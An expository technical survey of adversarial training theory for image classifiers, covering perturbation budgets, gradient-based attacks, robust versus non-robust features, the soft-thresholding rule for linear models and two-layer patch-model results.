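# Adversarial training in sparse-signal data models: when it learns robust features and when it fails

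## Adversarial training, perturbation budgets and sparse-signal models

Adversarial training perturbs each of a classifier's training inputs, within a fixed limit, to raise the classifier's loss, then adjusts the classifier to lower its loss on the perturbed inputs. Researchers developed it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that differ imperceptibly from ordinary ones but that a trained network misclassifies. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed how an image network classified a photograph by shifting pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

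In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) describe adversarial training as still the most effective empirical defence. But networks trained this way often reach low robust error on their training data and high robust error on test data, a failure known as robust overfitting. It is very hard to prove anything about large networks and real photographs, so theorists have turned to small networks and artificial data, in which a few strong signals carry the label among many weak features or much noise. Some of their theorems show that adversarial training yields robust features, while others show that it fits noise or leaves the classifier easier to fool than ordinary training would.

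### The objective and the two errors

Write x for an input, y for its label, θ for the network's weights and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from y. Ordinary training on unperturbed inputs, or clean training, seeks weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximum inside that average:

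minimise over θ: E [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over inputs and labels, δ is the perturbation, and ε is the budget, the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a stated norm. The inner maximization attacks a fixed network, and the outer minimization trains the network. In practice, training alternates between computing perturbations against the current weights and taking a gradient step on the perturbed inputs. It recomputes the perturbations after each step because the old ones may no longer be the worst. If the loss is small for every allowed perturbation, no allowed perturbation can fool the network. This guarantee does not cover larger perturbations or other kinds, such as rotations.

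For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the sign of the network's output f(x) is its prediction. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, define the two errors that matter as probabilities over new data:

clean error = P [ sign f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error = P [ some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives sign f(x + δ) ≠ y ]

Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Robust error can never be lower than clean error, because δ = 0 is always allowed, and the gap can be wide. Learning curves reproduced in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) show an adversarially trained network reaching clean test accuracy above 80% but robust test accuracy of only about 50% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The training budget can also differ from the test budget, and some of the later results depend on varying one while holding the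 other fixed.

### Measuring the budget

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 coordinates. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 allows every pixel to change by 0.01 at once, which gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. An ℓ2 budget of 1 allows the same perturbation. If the other pixels stay fixed, it also allows one pixel to change by 1, which is a hundred times the ℓ∞ limit.

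The choice of norm affects which classifiers are fragile. A linear classifier scores an input by a weighted sum of its coordinates. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If a weight vector of ℓ2 length 1 has all its weight on one coordinate, a budget of 0.01 shifts the score by at most 0.01. If the same length is spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, each weight is 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 100, and the same budget can shift the score by 1. Under an ℓ2 budget, the worst shift is ε times the ℓ2 length of the weight vector, so the two classifiers are equally vulnerable. A theorem about one norm therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

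Some analyses restrict the direction of the perturbation as well as its size. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) studies "directed attacks", which use their budget to reduce the information about the true class. Its image examples include a small black mask over part of the picture and motion blur on a bird.

### Finding the worst perturbation

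For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so training relies on an approximation. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses a single gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Each coordinate moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. For two-class logistic regression, this is exactly the worst ℓ∞ perturbation because the model is linear. For other networks, it is an estimate based on the local gradient. Allen-Zhu and Li use the version for any norm, the fast gradient method, which picks the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss under a linear approximation of the network. With an ℓ2 budget, this is a step of length ε along the gradient.

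Projected gradient descent repeats the step. It makes a small move of size α, returns the result to the nearest point of the allowed set if it has strayed outside (the projection, written Π), and computes a new gradient there:

xₜ₊₁ = Π ( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not find much worse perturbations, but granted that isolated, much worse ones might exist. This is why Allen-Zhu and Li distinguish the empirical robust error, measured against one particular attack, from the true robust error, which counts every perturbation within the budget. The empirical error can only be equal or lower, so a low value may mean that the network is robust or only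 that the attack is weak.

### Robust and non-robust features

The vocabulary of features comes largely from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines a feature as any function f from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label y, meaning the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an adversary chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each input. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called non-robust. It helps on clean inputs, but an adversary can perturb inputs so that it misleads the classifier.

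An example from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates these definitions. The first coordinate of the input equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d further coordinates is a normal variable with mean ηy, for a small η, and variance 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, any one of these d coordinates barely predicts the label. But their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time, more often than the first coordinate does.

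With an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, the adversary can shift every weak coordinate by 0.06 against the label. The mean of their average becomes −0.03y, so a classifier that relies on that average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong coordinate moves only from 1 to 0.94. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, its usefulness drops from 0.90 to 0.84, while that of each weak coordinate drops from 0.03 to −0.03.

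Two quantities from this example recur throughout the theory. Signal strength is the size of the label-carrying component of an input, measured in the same units as the budget. It is 1 for the strong coordinate and 0.03 for a weak one. Remaining signal is the signal strength left after the worst perturbation against it, which equals signal strength minus budget. A component is a robust feature if its remaining signal is large and non-robust if its remaining signal is negative, so the same component can be robust at one budget and non-robust at a larger one.

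The distinction between robust and non-robust features is less clear in real images. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits artificial cases, such as a robust feature combined with a useless one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the noise-like patterns that count as non-robust features are useful in the way that natural image features are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are perturbations that exploit a blind spot of one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. In artificial data, the theorist specifies the components, so it is clear which ones predict the label.

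### What "sparse" and "dense" refer to

Papers in this area all describe their signal as sparse, or could, but they mean different things by it.

In the sparse coding model of Allen-Zhu and Li, each input is a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, plus noise: x = Mz + ξ, where the columns of M are the dictionary vectors, z holds their coefficients and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d coefficients are non-zero, with k smaller than √d. In the case they present in most detail, k is d to the power 0.36, or roughly 28 for d = 10,000, ignoring constants. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of all the coefficients, so every dictionary vector matters for some inputs.

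In a patch model the input is a list of patches, and sparsity means that few of them hold the strong signal. Li and Li (2023) put the signal in exactly one patch and fill the others with Gaussian noise. They liken the signal patch to a cat's whisker and the noise to an uninformative background. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) puts a strong feature in a few patches and a weak feature of the same class in each of the many others. The simplest linear models have one strong coordinate among a great many, without patches or a dictionary.

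| Model | What is sparse | What fills the rest | Does the rest predict the label on new data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Active dictionary vectors | Noise | No |
| Li and Li, 2024 | Patches with a strong feature | Weak features, with noise added | Yes |
| Li and Li, 2023 | The single signal patch | Noise | No |
| Tsipras and colleagues | The single strong coordinate | Weak features | Yes |
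| Clarysse and colleagues | The single signal coordinate | Noise | No |

The last column matters most, because "dense" can describe two kinds of component. One is weak features that predict the label, as in the example with 10,000 coordinates. Clean training benefits from using these, and collecting more data does not remove them. The other is noise, which carries no information about the label on new data. A large enough network can still use noise to fit the training set by attaching a label to each input's random pattern, which is called noise memorisation. If two papers reach opposite conclusions about "dense" components, the first thing to check is whether the term refers to the same kind in both.

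### Why theorists use these models, and what they prove

Researchers can't read the signal strength directly from a photograph, but in an artificial model they set it as a parameter, along with the size of the noise, the number of weak features and the number of training inputs. They can then compare each parameter with ε and track how much of each component the weights learn during training. In current work, Lee and Chung use a signal patch among noise patches to study networks that learn from a robust teacher network, and *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) applies a similar model to a two-layer transformer.

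A "provable" result in this literature is a theorem about a specified data distribution, network and training procedure. For example, the main theorem of Li and Li's 2024 paper concerns a two-layer network trained with a one-step attack, and it holds with probability approaching one when the dimension d is sufficiently large. The conclusion still covers every perturbation within the budget, not just those the one-step attack finds. The theorem states that robust error tends to zero as d grows, but it gives no figure for any particular d. It also does not certify the robustness of any network trained on photographs, and Li and Li leave deep networks and multi-step attacks to future work.

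A proof about a data model does not show that the model resembles real data, so experiments are needed to test whether a mechanism carries over to images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a simple Gaussian problem on which a classifier can reach perfect clean accuracy after training against an arbitrarily strong adversary, even one that leaves almost all the data effectively mislabelled. This does not happen on CIFAR-10.

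### Three accounts

Research on these models has produced three accounts of what adversarial training does. Yuanzhi Li co-authored the main paper behind each, so they are perhaps better read as results about different data and perturbation budgets than as rival positions.

According to Li and Li (2024), clean training produces adversarial examples because it mainly learns non-robust features, which are weak but dense. Adversarial training learns less of these features and more of the robust ones, which are strong but sparse.

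*Purification of learned features.* Allen-Zhu and Li hold that clean training already finds a large part of the robust features, but also adds a dense mixture to each neuron's weights. This mixture is a small sum of nearly all the dictionary vectors, and it makes the network vulnerable to small perturbations. In their account, adversarial training mainly removes these mixtures, without learning new robust features or discarding old ones, and otherwise leaves the weights nearly unchanged.

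In Li and Li's 2023 account, an adversarially trained network learns only part of the true feature, then classifies perturbed training inputs correctly by memorising the noise in each input. It classifies new clean inputs well but fails on new perturbed ones, a pattern called robust overfitting.

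## Linear models: the budget decides which features are kept

For linear classifiers, the idea that adversarial training favours strong features over weak ones can be stated exactly. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each coordinate gets weight in proportion to its signal strength minus ε, and a coordinate whose signal strength is below ε gets none. Under an ℓ2 budget, with equal noise in every coordinate, the same calculation gives a weight vector whose direction does not depend on ε.

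### The shrinkage rule

The margin of a linear classifier with weights w, on an input x with label y, is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Since the worst ℓ∞ perturbation shifts the score w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, the worst margin is

y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is that sum, called the ℓ1 norm.

Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that x = yμ + noise, where the noise is normal, independent across coordinates and of standard deviation σ in each. The worst margin is then a normal variable with mean w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, which gives

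robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below t. The best weights are those that make the fraction largest. Its numerator is a sum of terms wⱼμⱼ − ε|wⱼ|, one for each coordinate. If each weight has the same sign as its mean, the term equals |wⱼ|(|μⱼ| − ε). When |μⱼ| is below ε, any non-zero weight makes this negative, so the best weight is zero. Among the other coordinates, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the fraction is largest when the weights are proportional to |μⱼ| − ε. The solution is

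wⱼ = sign(μⱼ) · max(|μⱼ| − ε, 0)

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. The weight on coordinate j has magnitude equal to the signal strength |μⱼ| minus the budget, or zero if that difference is negative. These weights give the best robust accuracy, Φ(‖w‖₂/σ).

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, also prove the rule for classes of unequal size, where the weights stay the same and only the cut-off between the classes moves. Their theorem compares only linear classifiers. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) adapts an earlier proof that non-linear classifiers do no better. In the proof, the adversary shifts the mean of every weak coordinate to zero and the mean of every strong coordinate by ε towards the other class. Even a classifier designed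 with knowledge of this shift would still have to separate two Gaussian classes with the shrunken means, and no classifier can do that with accuracy above Φ(‖w‖₂/σ). Pushing the weak coordinates past zero would not help the adversary, because they would then predict the label in reverse.

Adversarial training minimises an average loss, whereas the derivation above minimises the error rate. With unlimited data, both give the same direction for w, because the worst margin has the same spread for all weight vectors of equal length. Any loss that falls as the margin grows is therefore smallest where the mean margin is largest. With few training inputs, this argument no longer holds, and adversarial training can lower robust accuracy.

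### An example with 10,004 coordinates

Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1, four coordinates have mean 1.5, and 10,000 have mean 0.05. Clean training on unlimited data gives w = μ, whose squared length is 4 × 2.25 + 10,000 × 0.0025 = 9 + 25 = 34. The weak coordinates account for about three quarters of the squared length, though each is almost useless by itself. The absolute weights sum to 6 + 500 = 506.

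At ε = 0.1 the mean worst margin of this classifier is 34 − 0.1 × 506 = −16.6. Its standard deviation is √34, or 5.83, so the mean lies 2.85 standard deviations below zero and robust accuracy is about 0.2%. The shrinkage rule sets all 10,000 weak weights to zero and leaves equal weights on the four strong coordinates. With each of these weights set to 1, the mean worst margin is 4 × 1.4 = 5.6 and the standard deviation is 2, so robust accuracy is about 99.7%. Clean accuracy falls only slightly, from almost 100% to 99.87%.

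The table gives robust accuracy at several budgets.

| ε | Clean-trained classifier | Four strong coordinates only | Best possible classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 99.99% | 99.87% | above 99.99% |
| 0.03 | 99.94% | 99.84% | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 84% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

At ε = 0.03 the weak features are still robust, each with a remaining signal of 0.02. The best classifier keeps all of them, but at less than half their former weight, while the strong weights shrink only from 1.5 to 1.47. Discarding the weak features would raise robust error from 0.02% to 0.16%, which is worse than the clean-trained classifier's 0.06%.

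Below ε = 0.05, adversarial training reweights the features without removing any. At ε = 0.05, all the weak coordinates drop out. From there up to ε = 1.5, the best classifier keeps equal weights on the four strong coordinates, but its robust accuracy falls from 99.8% to 50%. At ε = 1.5 and above, no signal remains and no classifier can do better than guessing. The selection account therefore applies only to a range of budgets, which in this example runs from 0.05 to 1.5.

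If the coordinates have different amounts of noise, the same derivation divides each remaining signal by the variance of its coordinate. Noise then affects how much weight a kept coordinate gets, but whether it is kept depends only on the size of its signal compared with the budget. The rule can therefore drop a reliable coordinate and keep a less reliable one with a larger signal. For example, a coordinate with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.01 has the right sign on clean data in all but about one case in three million, yet the rule gives it no weight at ε = 0.1.

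### When the strong feature is sometimes wrong

In the example above, the strong features together were nearly always right, so giving up the weak ones cost little. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues the single strong coordinate has the wrong sign with probability 1 − p, or 5% in their example, and the many weak coordinates of mean ηy are what a classifier needs in order to correct it. Their main theorem states that, for an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η, every classifier satisfies

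robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%. The bound applies to non-linear classifiers too, and more training data does not loosen it.

The proof turns on inputs that look alike. Take an input with label +1 whose strong coordinate is correct. The adversary shifts each weak coordinate by 2η, so that its mean becomes −η. The perturbed input now has exactly the distribution of a clean input with label −1 whose strong coordinate happens to be wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it answers −1 on at least four fifths of them. It must then give the same answer on four fifths of the perturbed inputs, where the label is +1. Since 95% of inputs have a correct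 strong coordinate, robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. (Spending the allowed clean errors on other inputs gives a lower figure.)

The budget of 2η is twice the threshold in the shrinkage rule. An adversary with ε = η can already erase the weak features, which limits every classifier to a robust accuracy of p. But the proof relies on an adversary that can imitate the other class to connect robust accuracy with clean accuracy, and this requires a budget of 2η.

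A second theorem by Tsipras and colleagues covers training a support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalises small margins, when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Clean training on the full distribution gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at a budget of 2η. Adversarial training gives clean and robust accuracy of p at any budget below 1, because the classifier relies only on the strong coordinate. Clean accuracy falls because the adversary can reverse the features that could have corrected the strong coordinate's errors.

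Their experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, showed a similar pattern. The clean-trained classifier put weight even on pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Clean training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This is good evidence for the selection account, at least for linear models of simple images. For neural networks, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it on the full data sets.

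One objection to reading the theorem as a general law is that, as *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues, the perturbed inputs in this model are not proper adversarial examples. In the paper's example, the strong coordinate is right with probability 0.9, and there is one weak coordinate, with η = 3. An input with label +1 has the wrong strong coordinate, and the perturbation moves its weak coordinate from 3 to −3. By Bayes' rule, the odds that such a perturbed input belongs to class −1 are about 600 million to one, so a classifier that answers −1 is hardly making a mistake. The theorem still holds if the perturbed input keeps its original label, as in the usual definition of robust error. That convention is natural for images when a person would see no change, but a purely statistical model has no such observer to justify it.

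The other objection is that the trade-off is not intrinsic in image classification. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that images from different classes that lie close together are too rare to appear in the test sets of curated benchmarks, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those sets should exist. Tsipras and colleagues allow for this possibility, but point out that current networks may still rely on non-robust features and would lose accuracy when adversarial training removes them. The two positions are compatible, because such a classifier could exist without training finding it.

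### Why an ℓ2 budget selects nothing

Under an ℓ2 budget the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. With equal noise in every coordinate, the formula for robust accuracy becomes

robust accuracy = Φ( w·μ / (σ‖w‖₂) − ε/σ )

The budget ε now appears only in the second term, which does not contain w. The best direction is therefore μ for every ε, the same direction that clean training finds.

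In the example with 10,004 coordinates, the clean-trained classifier has a robust accuracy of Φ(5.83 − 3), or 99.8%, under an ℓ2 budget of 3. Dropping the weak features and using only the four strong coordinates lowers this to Φ(3 − 3), or 50%, although it raised robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

With 10,004 coordinates, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1 × √10,004, or about 10, if it is spread over all of them. The distance from either class mean to the clean decision boundary is only 5.83, so the adversary can push a point at the mean across it. But the same budget limits the change in any strong coordinate to 0.1, which leaves those coordinates safe. An ℓ2 budget gives them no such protection.

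Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for two Gaussian classes with equal noise, this classifier has the lowest robust error of any classifier under an ℓ2 budget, and that it also minimises clean error when the classes are equally common. With unequal classes, the direction stays the same, but the cut-off moves towards the rarer class's mean and a trade-off appears. In one of their examples, the mean has length 1, the rarer class makes up 20% of the data, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. By their formula, the cut-off moves along μ from 0.69 to 1.39, past the rarer class's mean at 1. Clean error rises from about 11% to 14%, while robust error falls from about 21% to 19%.

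Equal noise is essential to the result. If coordinate j has variance σⱼ², maximising robust accuracy under an ℓ2 budget gives

wⱼ = μⱼ / (σⱼ² + c)

where c is zero at ε = 0 and grows with the budget. The budget acts as though every coordinate had extra noise. Suppose that one coordinate has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Clean training gives the second ten times the weight of the first. At an ℓ2 budget of about 0.51, c equals 1 and the first has five times the weight of the second. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget can thus reverse the ranking of two features, but it never sets a weight to zero, as long as ε is smaller than the length of μ.

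### Training on a finite sample

All of this assumes unlimited data. When there are more coordinates than training inputs, a linear classifier can usually fit the training set perfectly with many different weight vectors. The training algorithm then affects which one is found.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, study gradient descent with the exponential loss, exp(−margin), on linearly separable training data. Clean training is known to turn w towards the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary has the largest possible ℓ2 distance to the nearest training input. They prove that adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget smaller than that distance converges to the same direction. The argument resembles the one for unlimited data. For weight vectors of length 1, the adversary subtracts the same ε from every margin,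 so the ranking of directions does not change.

Adversarial training converges faster than clean training if the budget is chosen to suit the number of steps. After T steps, the error in direction is of order 1/√T for adversarial training, up to logarithmic factors, and 1/log T for clean training. For a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 0.001 against 0.07. So after the same limited training time, an adversarially trained classifier and one trained on clean data may well differ in robustness under an ℓ2 budget, even though both converge to the same solution.

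With an ℓ∞ budget, training has a different limit, the weight vector w of length 1 that maximises the smallest training margin minus ε‖w‖₁. This favours vectors with a small ℓ1 norm. Li and colleagues show that if the budget is so large that some allowed perturbation makes the training set inseparable, adversarial training has a single finite solution, equivalent to clean training with a penalty on ‖w‖₁. The lasso, a statistical method, uses the same penalty to drive small weights to zero.

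Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, use this convergence result to study how the solution performs on new data when some training labels are wrong. Their inputs have the form yμ + noise, with far more coordinates than training inputs. Training fits every label, including the wrong ones, but they prove that both clean and robust error can still come close to the share of wrong labels, which is the lowest achievable error. This requires moderate budgets and a signal μ whose ℓ2 length grows faster than the fourth root of the dimension d.

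The choice of norm also affects their bound on robust error. The perturbation budget enters the bound as ε for the ℓ2 norm and as ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p) for an ℓp norm with p above 2. The latter approaches ε√d as p grows and the norm approaches ℓ∞, so with d = 10,000 it is up to 100 times as large as the ℓ2 value.

Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 50 training inputs and 10% wrong labels. When the signal had length d^0.3 or d^0.4, robust error fell steadily towards 10% as d increased. With length d^0.2, it first fell and then rose. Training error was zero throughout. These results show that fitting noise need not ruin robustness in a linear model, but the proof relies on noise in so many dimensions that different inputs are nearly orthogonal. Other analyses find that fitting noise does ruin robustness in networks.

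Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses stochastic gradient descent that uses each input once, on Gaussian data with an ℓ2 budget. As the dimension grows, the learning curve approaches the solution of a system of differential equations, so one can calculate the adversarial loss at any point in training.

The clearest result is for least squares, where the model predicts a number and r is its error. The worst perturbation raises the squared loss to

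½(|r| + ε‖w‖₂)² = ½r² + ε|r|‖w‖₂ + ½ε²‖w‖₂²

The last term is the penalty used in ridge regression, which shrinks all weights smoothly. The middle term also penalises large weights, with a strength that depends on the current error. Sabelli proves that the loss evolves, up to constant factors, like that of ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that both adjust during training. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem. However, no constant learning rate guarantees that every step moves closer to the best weights, whereas such a rate exists for ordinary least squares without label noise. The analysis supports the contrast between the norms, since a ridge penalty only shrinks weights, while an ℓ1 penalty can set some of them to zero.

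### Strong features that are spurious

The shrinkage rule ranks features by signal strength, regardless of whether they will still predict the label in other circumstances. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs, most training images show water birds against water and land birds against land. A classifier can do well on these images by using the background, but then fail on a land bird against water.

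*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses a data model with two Gaussian features. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious one agrees with it in a fraction ζ of training inputs but only half of test inputs. Earlier work had reported that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features under ℓ2 budgets, and under ℓ∞ budgets when the spurious feature has the larger scale. Wang and colleagues find that both kinds of perturbation lower accuracy on the shifted test data when the correlation is severe and the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core one. But ℓ∞ perturbations can raise that accuracy when the correlation is moderate or when the core feature is easier to separate.

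The shrinkage rule roughly explains this. If the spurious feature has mean μ₂ when it agrees with the label and −μ₂ when it does not, its average signal is (2ζ − 1)μ₂. With μ₂ = 1 and ζ = 0.7, this is 0.4, compared with 1 for a core feature of the same scale. Subtracting an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 from both raises the ratio of core to spurious signal from 2.5 to 3. With μ₂ = 2 and ζ = 0.95, the spurious feature's average signal is 1.8, and the same subtraction increases its relative advantage over the core feature.

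The theory of Wang and colleagues covers a simplified procedure that trains a classifier on clean data, perturbs the data once against that classifier, and trains a second classifier on the perturbed data. In their simulations, ordinary adversarial training, which computes new perturbations at every step, gave matching patterns. All the data were synthetic and two-dimensional, and Wang and colleagues note that the separability of features is hard to measure in real images.

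### Sparse weights and sparse attributions

If ℓ∞ training removes weak features, explanations of the classifier's decisions should become shorter. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) tests this with feature attributions, which divide a model's output among the input's coordinates. Its main attribution method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient of the output along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input.

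The paper's theory covers a single step of training in a one-layer model, such as logistic regression. If a group of features is independent of the rest given the label, and ε exceeds the group's average strength, the average step shrinks the group's weights, taken together, in proportion to the excess. This threshold is the same as in the Gaussian derivation, but it doesn't require Gaussian data. It describes only the direction of a step, not the final weights. In a one-layer model, integrated gradients divide the output among coordinates in proportion to their contributions to the weighted sum, so a coordinate with zero weight gets zero attribution, and sparse weights give sparse attributions.

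The experiments used logistic regression on two tabular datasets, on mushrooms and spam e-mail, and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. In every case, adversarial training with some ℓ∞ budget made the attributions much sparser with little or no loss of clean accuracy. For logistic regression, clean training with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights did almost as well, as the link between ℓ∞ budgets and ℓ1 norms would suggest. For the convolutional networks, the penalty did much worse than adversarial training at equal clean accuracy, so the removal of individual weights does not fully explain why adversarial training makes a deep network's attributions sparse.

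## Two-layer networks that switch from weak dense features to strong sparse ones

In a linear model the features are fixed in advance, and training only sets their weights. A network with a hidden layer also learns which directions in the input to detect, and the order in which it learns them can affect the final classifier. Li and Li (2024) prove the selection account for a small convolutional network. They find that adversarial training at first learns mainly the weak, dense feature of each class, as clean training does, and then switches to the strong, sparse one.

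Li and Li moved to networks because linear models do not explain why clean training produces fragile classifiers. Under an ℓ2 budget, for example, clean training should already make a linear model robust. Their network has at least two kinds of solution with almost no clean loss, one with filters along the strong features and one with filters along the weak ones. The solution it learns therefore depends on the path that gradient descent takes. Lee and Chung place the work in "feature learning theory", which studies such paths on data made of patches.

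### The patch model

An input belongs to one of k classes and consists of P patches, each a vector of d numbers. Every class y has a strong feature vector u_y and a weak feature vector v_y. These 2k vectors all have length 1 and lie along different coordinate axes. The patches of an input of class y are

xₚ = α·u_y + noise, in a few patches

xₚ = β·v_y + noise, in all the others

The strengths α and β may vary slightly between patches. The noise is Gaussian, and its length in each patch is comparable to β, so a weak patch looks much like noise. Li and Li compare the strong patches to a cat's ears or an elephant's nose, and the weak ones to the animal's texture blended into a random background.

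For one feature to be strong, α must be much larger than β. For the other to be dense, the sum of β^τ over the weak patches must be much larger than the sum of α^τ over the strong patches, for some exponent τ of at least 3. The ℓ∞ budget ε is at least of the order of β and far below α, so the adversary can erase the weak feature while the strong one keeps most of its signal.

### The network and the training attack

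The network has m filters for each class and applies every filter to every patch. Its output for class i is

F_i(X) = Σᵣ Σₚ h(w_{i,r} · xₚ)

where w_{i,r} is the r-th filter of class i. The predicted class is the one with the largest output. The activation h is a smoothed version of the ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero:

h(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0

h(z) = z^q / (q·ϱ^(q−1)) for 0 ≤ z ≤ ϱ

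h(z) = z − (1 − 1/q)·ϱ for z ≥ ϱ

Li and Li take q = 3 and a small threshold ϱ, so the slope of h is (z/ϱ)² up to the threshold and 1 beyond it. A filter gets almost no update from a patch it barely matches, and the updates grow as the match improves.

Clean training runs gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, starting from small random weights. Adversarial training first changes each input by one gradient step of size η̃ that lowers the output for the correct class, with the change in each coordinate limited to ε. Up to that limit, the change is proportional to the gradient, unlike in the fast gradient sign method. The attack therefore hardly changes the inputs at the start of training, when small weights and a nearly flat activation make the gradient small.

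### What the theorems state

Both theorems hold with high probability for sufficiently large d, after a number of steps polynomial in d. The clean-trained network correctly classifies all its training inputs and almost all new clean inputs, and it still classifies almost all new inputs correctly when their strong features are deleted. But a simple perturbation makes it misclassify almost every input. In each weak patch, it removes β·v_y and inserts ε·v_y′, where v_y′ is the weak feature of a randomly chosen other class, and it leaves the strong patches unchanged. This perturbation does not depend on the trained weights, which Li and Li suggest could help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often also work on another.

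The adversarially trained network classifies new inputs correctly even without their weak features, and its robust error tends to zero, though the proof may not cover every perturbation within the budget. In a talk on this work, *Theoretical Understanding of Adversarial Examples*, Li (2025) describes the contrast with clean training in terms of the filters. After clean training, the largest overlap of any filter with its class's weak feature is far greater than the largest overlap with the strong one. After adversarial training, the reverse is true.

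Clean accuracy stays high in both cases because this model's strong feature always agrees with the label, unlike the strong coordinate in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

### Why clean training learns the weak feature

Suppose that there is no noise. Each filter of class i is then approximately A·u_i + B·v_i, where A and B measure how much of the strong and the weak feature it has learned. Write s for the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong classes and η for the learning rate. One step of clean training changes the coefficients as follows, with E the average over inputs of class i:

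A ← A + (η/k) · E[ s · Σ_strong h′(αA)·α ]

B ← B + (η/k) · E[ s · Σ_weak h′(βB)·β ]

Early in training s is roughly constant, and the slope h′(z) is (z/ϱ)^(q−1). The updates simplify to

A ← A + c · A^(q−1) · Σ_strong α^q

B ← B + c · B^(q−1) · Σ_weak β^q

with the same c in both lines. One factor of the signal strength comes from the patch itself, because the gradient is proportional to it. The other q − 1 factors come from the slope of the activation. With q = 3, a patch with twice the signal therefore counts eight times as much.

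In Li and Li's simulation, one patch has α = 2 and fifteen have β = 1. The sums are 2³ = 8 for the strong feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the weak one, so from equal starting values B initially grows almost twice as fast as A. The gap then widens because each coefficient's growth rate is proportional to its own square. In a continuous-time approximation, A reaches only about 2.1 times its starting value by the time B has grown a hundredfold.

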